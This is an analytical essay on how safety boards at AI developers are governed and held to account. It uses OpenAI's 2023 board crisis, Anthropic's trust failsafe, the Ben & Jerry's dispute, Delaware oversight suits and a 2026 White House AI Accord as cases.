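A failsafe may also make it easier to raise money, which developers need to build their models. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI's crisis, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. Investors have more reason to believe such an answer if they can overrule the trustees.

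Fried and Reiter rely on only two failures, though, and both have other possible explanations, such as poor preparation. They also treat stockholders as reasonable judges of whether guardians have gone too far, which is doubtful when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose the trustees' directors block a release that would earn the team $100 million. Blocking it costs the team $100 million if the model is harmless, and $80 million if the model would cause the losses in the earlier example, where the team expected to pay $20 million in damages. Stockholders would be almost as angry at a wise decision as at a foolish one, so their vote would be a poor test of whether the directors were right.

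The new arrangement may do better in one respect. Employees who have pledged their shares to charity gain less from a risky release than ordinary investors do, and some of them understand the models, so they may refuse to help the founders end a Trust that has stopped something dangerous. But they also work for those founders. Fried and Reiter wrote before the listing and defended a power that belonged to investors. Their argument is harder to make for a power that depends on the founders, because such a power protects executives from oversight as well as investors from losses.

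Anthropic could keep a failsafe without giving anyone a quick way around a safety decision by requiring a 60-day wait between a vote to end the Trust and the loss of its powers. The directors' decisions would stay in force during that time. Stockholders could still remove trustees who had become reckless, but not in time to cancel a three-week safety delay.

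## How OpenAI's board was replaced in November 2023

In 2023, nobody had the formal power to overrule OpenAI's directors. A nonprofit without stockholders controlled the company, and the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors. They could dismiss the chief executive at any time. They dismissed Sam Altman in November, but he returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

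The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Investor Reid Hoffman, former congressman Will Hurd, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, left before the autumn, and the board had not filled their seats. The remaining six were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders. OpenAI (2023) listed the outsiders as technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Helen Toner, of a security research centre at Georgetown University. None of them held shares in OpenAI.

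The board's three empty seats made it easier to dismiss Altman. Sutskever and the three outside directors had four votes, enough for a majority of the six remaining members. On a full board of nine, they would have had to persuade at least one more director.

### Five days

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the four directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. At noon Pacific time the next day, they told Altman he was being removed as chief executive and immediately published their statement, according to a reconstruction that the technology news site GeekWire made from court filings. They also removed Brockman from the board. Murati had told Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. By that night, Brockman and a few researchers had resigned.

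On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers drew up papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and members of their team.

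Most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter on Monday 20 November threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Some accounts give about 670 signatures from a staff of 700, and others give 700 from a staff of 770. People kept signing during the day, so the lower count is probably an earlier one, and the staff figure of 700 looks like a rough guess. Out of 770 employees, 670 signatures would be 87 percent and 700 would be 91 percent. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed.

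Altman spent much of Tuesday exchanging messages with Microsoft executives about who should join a new board. Late that night, already 22 November on the east coast, OpenAI announced his return as chief executive. Meyer (2023) reported in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that Altman did not get his board seat back and faced an internal investigation. Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left.

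Neither the staff nor Microsoft had a vote on replacing the board. Formally, the old directors appointed the new ones, as Altman and Taylor both pointed out in court in 2026. The board had always chosen its successors this way.

### Rival explanations

The directors said in their statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, which made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no examples, and many people guessed that the board had discovered something dangerous in a new model.

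The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to a summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had hurried, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to their concerns. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended.

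Readers have reason to be careful with these findings. Altman had proposed Taylor as a director, the plan they agreed with Microsoft was for Taylor to handle the investigation, and OpenAI published only a summary. But the lawyers found that the old board's statement had described its reasons accurately, so they did not simply take Altman's side. According to the Daily Journal, Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith.

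Much of the detail came out through a lawsuit by Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor. He sued Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming that they had abandoned the nonprofit's mission. At the trial in spring 2026, McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior managers (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She and Toner had learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from social media. Altman said that he regarded it as a research preview of existing technology, and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

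Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. At the outsiders' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it to them as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman, who he thought would find a way to end the discussions. Most of his screenshots came from Murati, and he had not checked several of the allegations with the people they concerned. In his deposition, he said the process was rushed because the board lacked experience, and that he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge was.

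One of the allegations did involve safety. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Sutskever's memo apparently described the same episode, which concerned GPT-4 Turbo, but he admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

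The dismissal therefore differs from the decision in the hospital example, where directors have to judge whether a particular model is too dangerous. No director has testified to making such a judgement. But directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about a safety review cannot make one properly. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, assumed their version of events was true and said a board could not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

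Altman denied being dishonest, according to CBS News. Nadella said the board had never given him a specific explanation, and wondered whether jealousy or poor communication had played a part. Musk's lawsuit alleged breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. In May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Because the case was about those claims, the verdict did not settle whether the directors had been right about Altman.

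### What each side could threaten

According to California Insider, Altman later said on a podcast that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a kind of governance failure. The power fell short because people outside the board could harm the board more than it could harm them.

| Party | What it could do | What made this difficult |
|---|---|---|
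| Staff | Leave together, with their skills and their knowledge of the models | They would lose unvested shares (shares they had not yet earned) and leave the models behind |
| Microsoft | Hire them, give them computers and go on using OpenAI's technology under its licence | The cost, and the chance that competitors would hire some of them first |
| Altman and Brockman | Lead the new team | Only the board could give them OpenAI back |
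| The board | Refuse to resign, keep a new chief executive, or merge OpenAI with another developer | It might end up governing a company with hardly any staff |

Microsoft estimated that hiring the team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match its members' pay and unvested shares. That averages more than $32 million for each of the 770 people, though the amounts must have varied enormously. Nadella testified that he did not want to hire them, but that losing them to competitors would have been worse.

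The staff also stood to gain from a pending share sale. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $80 billion, roughly 2.8 times the $29 billion valuation in the previous sale. After the dismissal, investors began pulling out of such purchases and considered valuing the shares at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. The sale to Thrive closed in February 2024, three months after Altman returned.

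An employee who cared only about money therefore had two good prospects, Altman's return or a matching offer from Microsoft, and one terrible one, staying at an OpenAI whose shares might be worthless. Signing the letter made that last outcome less likely and had almost no downside. This doesn't show that money was the main motive, since people who were loyal to Altman, or angry about a decision nobody had explained to them, would also have signed. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his own shares.

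According to Sutskever, when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that this could be consistent with its mission. She was right in principle, because a nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity has no duty to preserve a company in all circumstances. But threatening to let OpenAI collapse would have given the directors little leverage. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would probably have built much the same models there, with no nonprofit overseeing them.

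The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever told lawyers that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about the idea, Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Microsoft might have been able to stop the merger, because its investment under the 2019 partnership agreement gave it an effective veto over mergers and changes to OpenAI's structure, though no say in who sat on the nonprofit's board.

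Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the directors because it made the staff's threat more credible (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). In an invented example of how an offer can do this, the directors value an intact OpenAI under a chief executive they trust at 100, Altman's return with a new board at 60, and an OpenAI that has lost most of its staff at 20.

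If there is a 30 percent chance that the staff will leave, the directors should refuse to resign, because refusing gives them a 70 percent chance of 100 and a 30 percent chance of 20, an average of 76. If Microsoft's job offer raises the chance of a mass departure to 80 percent, refusing is worth only 36, and they should resign. The tipping point is 50 percent, where refusing is worth 60, the same as resigning. Microsoft could therefore change the outcome without having a vote or making a threat of its own.

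The directors still had bargaining power because only they could lawfully reinstate Altman. Under the settlement, Altman stayed off the board during the investigation and D'Angelo remained a director.

Microsoft had some influence over who joined the new board, but not full control. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors, according to GeekWire. Neither joined the board. Summers got a seat even though Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought he was too risky. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his own suggestions. The board was legally free to ignore them, but Altman was asking an important supplier whether it would accept the people who would oversee him.

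### Had the team given up control?

Team production theory assumes that team members would lose a lot by leaving. OpenAI's staff could take their most valuable contribution, their skill, with them. Their unvested shares should have given them a reason to stay, but Microsoft largely removed that reason in a single weekend by preparing to match the shares.

This part of the theory explains the result well, because the board controlled the company's assets and could decide who ran it but couldn't make researchers work there. The theory also helps explain why other boards survive their employees' anger, since few companies have a supplier that would consider spending $25 billion to hire their entire staff.

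Blair and Stout also expect team members to value an independent board as protection against a powerful insider, but almost the entire team at OpenAI sided with Altman against the board, as employees of the grocery chain Market Basket had sided with an insider in 2014. Perhaps OpenAI's staff trusted Altman, or feared the company's collapse more than they feared him. The theory allows for either explanation, but it would be more useful if it predicted when a team will defend its board or turn against it.

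The board's defenders can reply that it was never meant to mediate. Its directors had a duty to humanity and no obligation to serve the joint interests of the staff, Altman and Microsoft, so those parties had no particular reason to expect the board to protect them. Unlike the directors Blair and Stout describe, OpenAI's directors had a mission that might one day require them to make all three unhappy, and they had no way to hold them together if that happened.

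That seems to be the most useful reading for safety boards. A board that protects people outside the company will sometimes have to act against the whole team, and its legal powers will be less effective if the team can leave and continue its work elsewhere. But researchers who cared more about safety than about their shares could also use the staff's leverage to support a board that had stopped a release.

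### Amoral drift

Amoral drift is Hart and Zingales's term for the tendency of listed companies to give up their social commitments over time. It begins when a small stockholder sells to a harmful bidder because her vote is very unlikely to decide the outcome. Suppose the bidder offers her $5 above the market price for her one share, and she would give up $1,000 to prevent the harm if the decision were hers alone. If her share has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing to sell is worth only 10 cents to her, which is less than the $5 she would gain, so she sells.

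Directors who expect such a bid may adopt the more harmful strategy themselves, because a higher share price makes a takeover less likely. Many directors also believe the law obliges them to maximise share value, so they may adopt that strategy even when there is no bidder.

Hart and Zingales suggest several defences, including commitments in the charter, shares with extra votes, and boards like those of charitable foundations. All of them take power away from ordinary stockholders. OpenAI had limited stockholders' power about as much as a company can. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that stockholders were the wrong people to guard against.

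The paper argues that because young companies have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them, they offer scarce researchers and important suppliers a stake in future profits. It calls those who accept "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any stockholder does, but they can also bring the company to a halt. A research team that resigns may be irreplaceable, whereas shares that a stockholder sells just pass to someone else.

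A stake in profits also changes how much risk people want the company to take. An employee on a fixed salary usually prefers caution, because she may lose her job if a gamble fails and gains little if it succeeds. Shares give her part of the gains. At an AI developer she also has less to fear from failure, because other companies are eager to hire her. Microsoft was in a similar position, with an investment in OpenAI and revenue from selling it computing power. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be practically paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

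The best evidence of pressure from Microsoft comes from before the dismissal. According to GeekWire, Murati testified that Altman told her in 2022 that OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to keep receiving Microsoft's investment. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales operation. When Altman asked in January 2023 when to start charging for ChatGPT, Nadella told him sooner was better. OpenAI had capped investors' profits to protect its mission, but Microsoft's finance chief said in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and not very constraining.

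The events of November 2023 are weaker evidence, and the paper itself describes its account of them as speculation. If the directors did not dismiss Altman over safety or the pace of development, bringing him back was not obviously a choice of profit over safety. Even an employee with no shares might have thought the board handled the matter badly and wanted different directors.

Later events fit the idea of drift somewhat better. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the directors he had suggested came from a safety background, and Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried about the new directors' lack of experience in the field. She left after learning late in 2024 that OpenAI was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI. The Superalignment team, which worked on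 keeping such systems under human control, also ended. But OpenAI also created its safety committee in 2024. These changes may have had causes unrelated to the board's replacement.

### Could the board have held out?

The directors could have explained their decision better. They had 52 pages of allegations but published only one general complaint. Murati wanted them to justify the decision more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Two or three well-documented examples that Friday might have kept some employees neutral and given Nadella the answer he said he was looking for.

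Few of the directors' examples were well documented. A detailed statement would probably also have identified Murati as a source on the day she took over from Altman. The directors could have asked an outside lawyer to check the memo first, but each extra week would have made Altman more likely to hear about it. Even a good explanation would not have reassured the investors who were about to buy the staff's shares.

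A prepared successor might have helped more. Murati had less than a day to prepare. Someone who already knew the directors' reasons and was willing to defend them could have spent that Friday talking to staff and to Microsoft. In the invented example, if a successor had reduced the chance of a mass departure from 80 to 45 percent, refusing to resign would have been worth 64 to the directors, compared with 60 for giving way.

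By reviewing an emergency succession plan every year, a board can prepare to replace its chief executive without revealing that it is considering dismissing him. But the candidates staff trust most usually work for the chief executive and may side with him. An outsider would owe him less but, like Shear, would have to win over employees they had never met.

Paying a developer's staff more in cash and less in shares might weaken their motive to revolt but make a revolt easier to carry out. Staff with fewer shares care less about the company's valuation, so they have less reason to oppose a decision that lowers it. They can also leave more easily, because a competitor can match a salary without much trouble, whereas an employee with large unvested shares loses them if she resigns.

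The timing of the dismissal also mattered because the share sale was still pending. If the directors had waited until it closed, many employees would already have had some of their money. But the directors would have risked a lawsuit if they had secretly planned to remove Altman while letting investors buy shares at a price based on his staying.

Agreements with suppliers look more promising, because Microsoft's job offer made it easy for hundreds of OpenAI employees to leave together. A developer could require its supplier to keep providing computing power for a year, whoever is chief executive. The agreement could also narrow the supplier's licence to the developer's technology if the supplier hires more than, say, a tenth of the developer's staff within a few months. A complete ban on hiring would be harder to defend, because such bans can break competition law and would trap employees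 who have good reasons to leave.

A young developer may not be able to get such terms. When OpenAI signed its first big agreement with Microsoft in 2019, Microsoft was contributing 85 percent of the money from limited partners. OpenAI now has more choice, because under a revised agreement that GeekWire described in May 2026, Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and OpenAI can offer its products through any cloud provider. A future board would be less dependent on one supplier in a crisis, but OpenAI's staff could still leave for many competitors.

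## Who holds a safety board to account

Secure terms, guaranteed funding and a neutral supplier would help a future board withstand the kind of pressure that OpenAI's former directors faced. They would also make it harder to correct the board or remove its members if it misjudged the risks, stopped doing its work or took up a cause of its own.

One option is to let a reviewer reverse a safety board's decisions without removing its members, but this helps only if the reviewer is right more often than the board. Suppose a board blocks 100 releases, 80 of them rightly and 20 wrongly, and mistakes in either direction are equally harmful. A reviewer who is right 75 percent of the time, compared with the board's 80 percent, would overturn 15 of the bad decisions but also 20 of the good ones, leaving 25 mistakes instead of 20.

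Few outsiders will know more about a model than a well-informed safety board, so it usually makes more sense for them to check how the board works than to decide each case again. They can also do this when a board never blocks anything and so leaves a reviewer no decision to overturn.

### Too little or too much

Some companies appoint mission guardians, who choose their own successors and can override investors. Fried and Reiter think companies do this because they believe three things: a company should serve society as well as its investors, directors chosen by investors will not do this, and guardians can represent society instead. Fried and Reiter doubt the third belief, and call guardians "agents without principals". A company can reward a director for raising profits because it can measure them, but it can't measure benefit to humanity well enough to base a guardian's bonus on it.

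The usual worry is that guardians will do too little because they give way to investors, founders and staff who own shares. Fried and Reiter also fear that guardians will do too much, which is why they welcome Anthropic's failsafe. A guardian who loses nothing by overreaching may harm investors and set back her own mission, a result they call "double trouble". They include harm to the mission in the definition because they concede that investors' losses alone might mean the arrangement was working as intended.

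Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission could conflict sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Patagonia and Bosch have mission bodies but no outside investors. Hershey and Novo Nordisk have investors, but the bodies that control them have aims that fit well with making money. Fried and Reiter believe the arrangements at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI ended in double trouble.

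### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and it became known for its progressive politics as well as its flavours. By 1999 its shares had lost almost half their peak value. Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought the company in 2000 and agreed to an unusual board to get the deal.

Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled the company's finances and operations. Nine of the board's eleven seats belonged to independent directors, who chose their own successors and could be removed only by a majority of the nine. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and it could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand.

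For two decades, the two sides settled their disputes in private. The directors say that in 2008 they persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. At times they also considered suing Unilever for breaking the agreement.

The public break came over Israel. Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's there under licence since the late 1980s, and his licence covered Israeli-controlled territory beyond the country's 1967 borders. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to end sales in that territory. In July 2020, under a new chair, Anuradha Mittal, the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers based on their location, so Zinger could not simply stop serving the settlements.

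On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022, because sales in the territory were inconsistent with its values. The company also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, had ordered that sentence added to the announcement against the board's wishes. The board told NBC that the announcement did not reflect its position.

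At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever holdings. New York's fund alone held $111 million of the shares. Customers in Israel brought class actions, the Israeli competition authority opened an investigation, and Zinger sued in the United States. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by transferring the rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names in Israel and the territory for as long as he liked.

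The board sued Unilever in July 2022, claiming that the transfer broke the agreement of 2000. They settled in December, with Unilever promising $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose in consultation with the company, and agreeing to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective. A later amendment set the almond purchases at $2 million a year for at least ten years. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked the donations and silenced the board's statements about Israel. Unilever denied the claims, and an arbitrator had already found its refusal of the first donations reasonable.

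Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years they had already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the parent company's two appointees. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

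### How much the case proves

Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors cost Unilever billions and ensured that the sales they had wanted to end would continue permanently. The evidence for the financial loss they describe is mixed. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a short period around the announcement, but it also published disappointing results at that time, and a press report from that month attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. Its chief executive announced his departure in 2022, after an activist investor had joined the board and Unilever had failed to buy GSK's consumer health business.

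The directors more clearly failed on their own terms, though not completely. Ben & Jerry's no longer licenses the sales it objected to, and the directors won promises of at least $25 million for causes they supported. Fried and Reiter also think the directors went beyond their remit, because the agreement tied the mission to the company's history and its charter called the mission nonpartisan. But the charter also refers to eliminating injustices in "international communities", so the directors could argue that they had stayed within their remit. A safety board with a duty to benefit humanity could easily have a similar dispute over what its mission means.

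*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) instead blames a parent company that nobody could check. Several facts support this. Unilever's appointee rewrote the announcement, Unilever gave away the Israeli business over the directors' objections, and the next parent changed the rules on who could serve. The directors could start a fight but lacked the power to carry out their decision. On this reading, a safety board needs its own channel to the public and control over what happens after it says no, and weakening it further would make things worse.

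We also can't learn much from two failures about how often such boards fail. If half of them eventually broke down, there would still be a one in four chance that the first two both did. Ben & Jerry's directors worked with Unilever for 21 years before the break, and OpenAI combined guardians with investors for about four, so there were two breakdowns in roughly 25 years of combined operation. OpenAI is also a doubtful example because accounts differ on why Sam Altman was dismissed. Fried and Reiter say safety was apparently part of the reason, while the law firm that investigated the dismissal blamed a breakdown in trust.

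A safety board's mission also differs from that of the ice cream directors, who wanted their company to take a position in a political conflict. Much of the damage came from people who disagreed with that position. A safety board that delays a model relies on test results, which other experts can check, and it will mostly anger people who lose money. Their losses don't show that the board failed if the delay spares outsiders larger losses.

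Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always fail, and they say they do not know whether OpenAI's are good for society. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. None of this undermines their narrower point that a board can damage its own mission when nobody can correct it.

As a compromise, OpenAI's present structure lets investors punish a few directors without taking over the board. Investors who hold two thirds of the shares outside the Foundation's control can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months. The Foundation appoints every director, so it would presumably choose the replacements.

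### The duty of oversight

Stockholders can also go to court. Delaware's duty of oversight comes from a 1996 decision about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into payments to doctors for referrals. Directors don't breach the duty just by making a wrong decision, but they do if they make no real attempt to set up a system to alert them to serious problems, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

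A breach counts as disloyalty, so a charter that excuses directors from damages for carelessness does not protect them. But a breach is hard to prove. The original decision, quoted in a guide for directors on Mondaq, requires "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight". For many years, judges dismissed most of these claims before trial.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a claim could succeed at that stage. Another ice cream company, Blue Bell, had caused a 2015 listeria outbreak that killed three people. A stockholder obtained the board's minutes and sued, alleging that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems, even though managers had received worrying test results for years. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead. It reasoned that food safety was "mission critical"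 for a company that only made ice cream, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it.

The Boeing case applied the same reasoning to aircraft. A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Stockholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss the subject regularly and had no procedure for hearing employees' safety complaints. The board's audit committee dealt with risk, but mainly financial risk.

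After the first crash, the directors accepted management's assurance that the plane was safe. In February 2019, weeks before the second crash, they decided to put off their own investigation.

In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that stockholders could pursue two claims against Boeing's directors: that they had failed to set up a system for monitoring safety, and that they had ignored the warning from the first crash. The court had to assume the allegations were true, and no trial followed, so it never found the directors liable. They settled two months later without admitting wrongdoing, and their insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, to keep at least three such directors, to appoint an ombudsperson for employees' concerns, and to report publicly on safety every year.

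These changes are sensible, and several resemble what a good safety board would need, but their effect is less clear. In January 2024, less than two years after the court approved the settlement, a panel blew off a new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. Nobody died. One accident does not show that the reforms were useless, but a better-informed board evidently could not guarantee safe work in the factory.

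### What these suits can do for outsiders

An oversight suit could help outsiders by frightening directors into asking about safety before anything goes wrong. It also lets stockholders obtain board minutes, which may later become public. It does little for people already harmed, because stockholders bring the suit on the company's behalf. The $237.5 million therefore went to Boeing, and the families of the dead had to bring their own claims.

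The size of a recovery depends on the company's losses and its directors' insurance, not on how much harm the public suffered. A settlement as large as Boeing's would be less than 1 percent of the $30 billion cost of the accident in the earlier example, and none of it would go to the victims.

A board can also satisfy the duty without doing much. In the hospital example, even the misleading slide that arrived on Sunday evening would help the directors argue that they had a reporting system. They would be in more trouble if an employee had written to them about the success rate of 6 in 20 and they had ignored her.

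Judges are also reluctant to apply the duty to ordinary business risks when the company has not broken the law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, whose software hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. The complaint alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the attack, but the court noted that the complaint did not identify a law the company had broken. A developer whose model helped a criminal enter a hospital network could use the same defence, though new safety laws weaken it. California, for example, now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a board that never checked whether the company was doing so would be easier to sue.

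These suits are a remedy for boards that do too little. An investor who thinks a safety board has been too cautious would have to challenge a business decision, which courts seldom overturn, or sue under public benefit law, which offers only weak claims.

### Checks from outside the company

The other outside checks differ mainly in who can use them and whether anyone has to listen.

| Check | Who can use it | What it can correct | Main gap |
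|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight suit | Stockholders | A board that has no way to learn of danger, or ignores it | Usually comes after the harm |
| State attorney general | Officials in California and Delaware, in OpenAI's case | Neglect of a nonprofit's mission | Much weaker over private trusts and ordinary companies |
| Published reasons | Anyone who reads them | Careless or inconsistent decisions | Readers can only complain |
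| Audit required by law | The auditor and whoever enforces the law | Controls that do not work | Depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may examine |
| White House Accord | Nobody has a formal right to enforce it | Whatever the signatories agree to fix | Voluntary |

State attorneys general are the strongest check on OpenAI's board. They supervise charities on the public's behalf, and can demand records, sue directors who neglect a nonprofit's purpose and ask a court to remove them. Because a court must agree to any removal, directors have more protection than if an official could dismiss them. The undertakings of October 2025 give the two attorneys general involved specific promises to enforce as well as a general duty.

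Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to give out grants. She also warned that it is hard to judge how well such a company is governed because the company has to publish so little. She said of the directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

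The attorneys general of Delaware and California could see more than the public does, but each handles all of a state's legal business and has few staff who understand AI models. Their incentives are also mixed, because Delaware earns a large share of its revenue from companies that incorporate there and OpenAI is a major employer in California. They are better placed to correct a nonprofit that does too little for its mission than one that is too cautious, because protecting investors from losses is not their concern.

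A safety board that publishes its reasons lets many more people check its work. Outsiders can compare its decisions, and experts who disagree can say why. The board would do well to disclose which releases it approved as well as which it blocked, since outsiders otherwise couldn't tell whether it had examined the approved ones carefully. Ben & Jerry's directors kept their disputes private for twenty years, so investors had little chance before the break to learn how they used their powers. When the directors wanted to explain themselves, they had to go to a television network because the chief executive controlled the company's website.

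Outside audits could show the public whether the published reasons match the evidence. Illinois will make such audits compulsory, so companies cannot stop them after a bad report. But a law that only requires an audit can still let a company hire an auditor it expects to be lenient. American companies could do this with their financial auditors until the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Congress then required a committee of independent directors at each listed company to hire and oversee the auditor.

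A safety board could do the same job, but it shouldn't be the only one to see the results. If the auditor reported to nobody else, the board could ignore a finding and no one outside would know. The auditor would need to examine how the board responded to earlier warnings and send at least a summary to a public official.

### What the White House Accord requires

The one-page Accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026 combines several of these ideas. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the text. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, assign an internal team to check that the controls work, "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", and designate an independent committee of its board of directors.

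The committee receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it is to "ensure any issues identified are remediated". But the text gives the committee no power to halt a release, hire the auditor or spend money. The text also does not define "independent", and the usual stock exchange definition allows large shareholdings.

Under the text, the auditor assesses only whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. In the hospital example, an auditor could confirm that a filter blocks every request on the company's list, even if the model still helps users break into networks in ways the list leaves out.

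The Accord names no auditors or supervising agency (Mondaq, *Trump's AI Accord*) and sets no single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The signatories are to meet regularly and write standards themselves. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions open.

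The Federal Trade Commission may be able to enforce the Accord indirectly. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised its compliance while ignoring the Accord might face a case. However, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the commissioners at will, and this president helped to launch the Accord.

The signatories have publicly welcomed the accord. Mark Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in each laboratory's technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

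On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA. They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before settling the standards that the auditor would check. The board committees only have to "aim" to meet by 31 January.

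Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee that might qualify. OpenAI's case is less clear because its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, while the Accord refers to a committee of the company itself. If OpenAI creates a second committee, it will have to decide which committee sees the auditor's findings first and what happens if the two disagree.

### A safety committee required by law

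The Accord allows that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In 2025 Fan and Nguyen had already called for a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee. They regard the special structures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as full of conflicts, and ask whether companies with grand public missions neglect ordinary governance. A legal requirement would address the safety concerns that led to those structures without relying on each founder to devise a solution.

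The main advantage of a law requiring a safety committee is that it would also apply to a company's competitors, which the company's own safety board cannot achieve. The law would not make every developer equally careful, but none could gain an advantage by having no committee. It would also give courts a definite requirement to enforce, because a board that never appointed the committee, or appointed one that never met, would have broken the law. Such a board would be easier to sue for failing in its oversight.

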